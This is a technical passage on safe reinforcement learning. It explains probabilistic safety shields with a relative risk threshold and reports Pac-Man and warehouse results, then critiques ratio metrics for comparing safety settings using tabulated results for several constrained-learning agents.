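Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their shield permits action a if

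δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the shield permits everything, and at δ = 1 only the safest actions. At δ = 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest.

| State | Risks of the three actions | At most 5% | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1%, 1.5%, 10% | first two | first two | first only |
| Dangerous | 40%, 60%, 90% | none | first two | first only |

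The relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it may permit a 60% risk. Lowering δ gives the agent more ways to make progress, but also raises the risk the agent may take, in proportion to the risk it can't avoid.

The ratio test is too strict when one action has no risk, because every action with any risk then fails unless δ is zero. If a household robot can always turn safely on the spot, for example, the shield would never allow a forward move with a one-in-a-million risk. The paper's introduction describes a different test, which would permit the move because it blocks an action only if its risk exceeds the lowest risk by more than a fixed amount.

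Jansen and colleagues compute the risks over the next ten steps, using a model of how other agents move. They assume that the agent makes the safest choices after the first action. This assumption is optimistic for a frozen policy, which will keep making its own choices among the permitted actions.

They also let δ vary. The program stores the risks in a table, so it can change δ at any time without recalculating them. It can use a stricter value in critical states, or lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards. This could free a robot that the shield has needlessly blocked. But a robot also stops making progress when its only route leads through a forbidden zone, and relaxing the shield then means giving up the rule.

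In a Pac-Man test, the agent learned with the shield in place. With one ghost in a small maze, it won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without a shield. With three ghosts, it won only 7%, compared with 1% without a shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, the shield acted only at the crossings nearest the crowded exit. Covering two crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 31%, covering eight raised it to 71%, and covering more had little effect. The warehouse result supports concentrating protection where the danger is, although these agents weren't frozen and none of the experiments compared different values of δ.

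### Comparing settings

The clearest way to compare settings of the safety weight is to plot each setting's violation rate against its task success rate. A designer can discard any setting that another beats on both. The plot doesn't show how many episodes were both safe and successful, so each point also needs its safe success rate.

Each setting can be reduced to one number. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) divides the percentage reduction in safety cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to an agent trained without constraints. It uses this ratio to tune and rank agents that learn from safe demonstrations. The table gives results for a simulated car that has to push an object. SafeQIL is the paper's own method, and the other two are existing ones.

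| Agent | Reward | Safety cost | Ratio | Pessimistic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.50 | 245.4 | – | – |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88.0 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| ICRL | 1.15 | 178.8 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

ICRL's ratio is twice SafeQIL's, although its safety cost is three times as high. The ratio measures how much a setting reduces violations from the baseline relative to the reward it loses, but not how large either change is. A setting that removes 5% of violations for 1% of the reward has the same ratio as one that removes 50% for 10%.

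The pessimistic version adds one standard deviation to each cost and subtracts one from each reward, which penalises erratic agents and reverses the ranking of ICRL and SafeQIL. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only three training runs. A person driving the car earned a reward of 7.46 with no safety cost. None of these agents is near the best possible trade-off, which a ratio measured from a weak baseline doesn't show.

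The ratio is also unstable when the loss of reward is small. In SafeDec's nine-cell averages, masking removed all the violations and 8.7% of the task success, a ratio of about 12. Reweighting removed 64% of the violations and 3.1% of the task success, a ratio of about 21. The higher ratio favours reweighting, although reweighting still broke the rule in 8.4% of episodes. If reweighting's loss of success were one standard error higher or lower, its ratio would be 13 or 47. If success had risen slightly, the ratio would have been negative.

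A safer procedure is to set the highest acceptable violation rate first, then choose the setting with the most safe successes among those within that limit. The designer should confirm the choice on new episodes, because the best setting in a sweep usually did well partly by luck. Confirming a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes with no violations.
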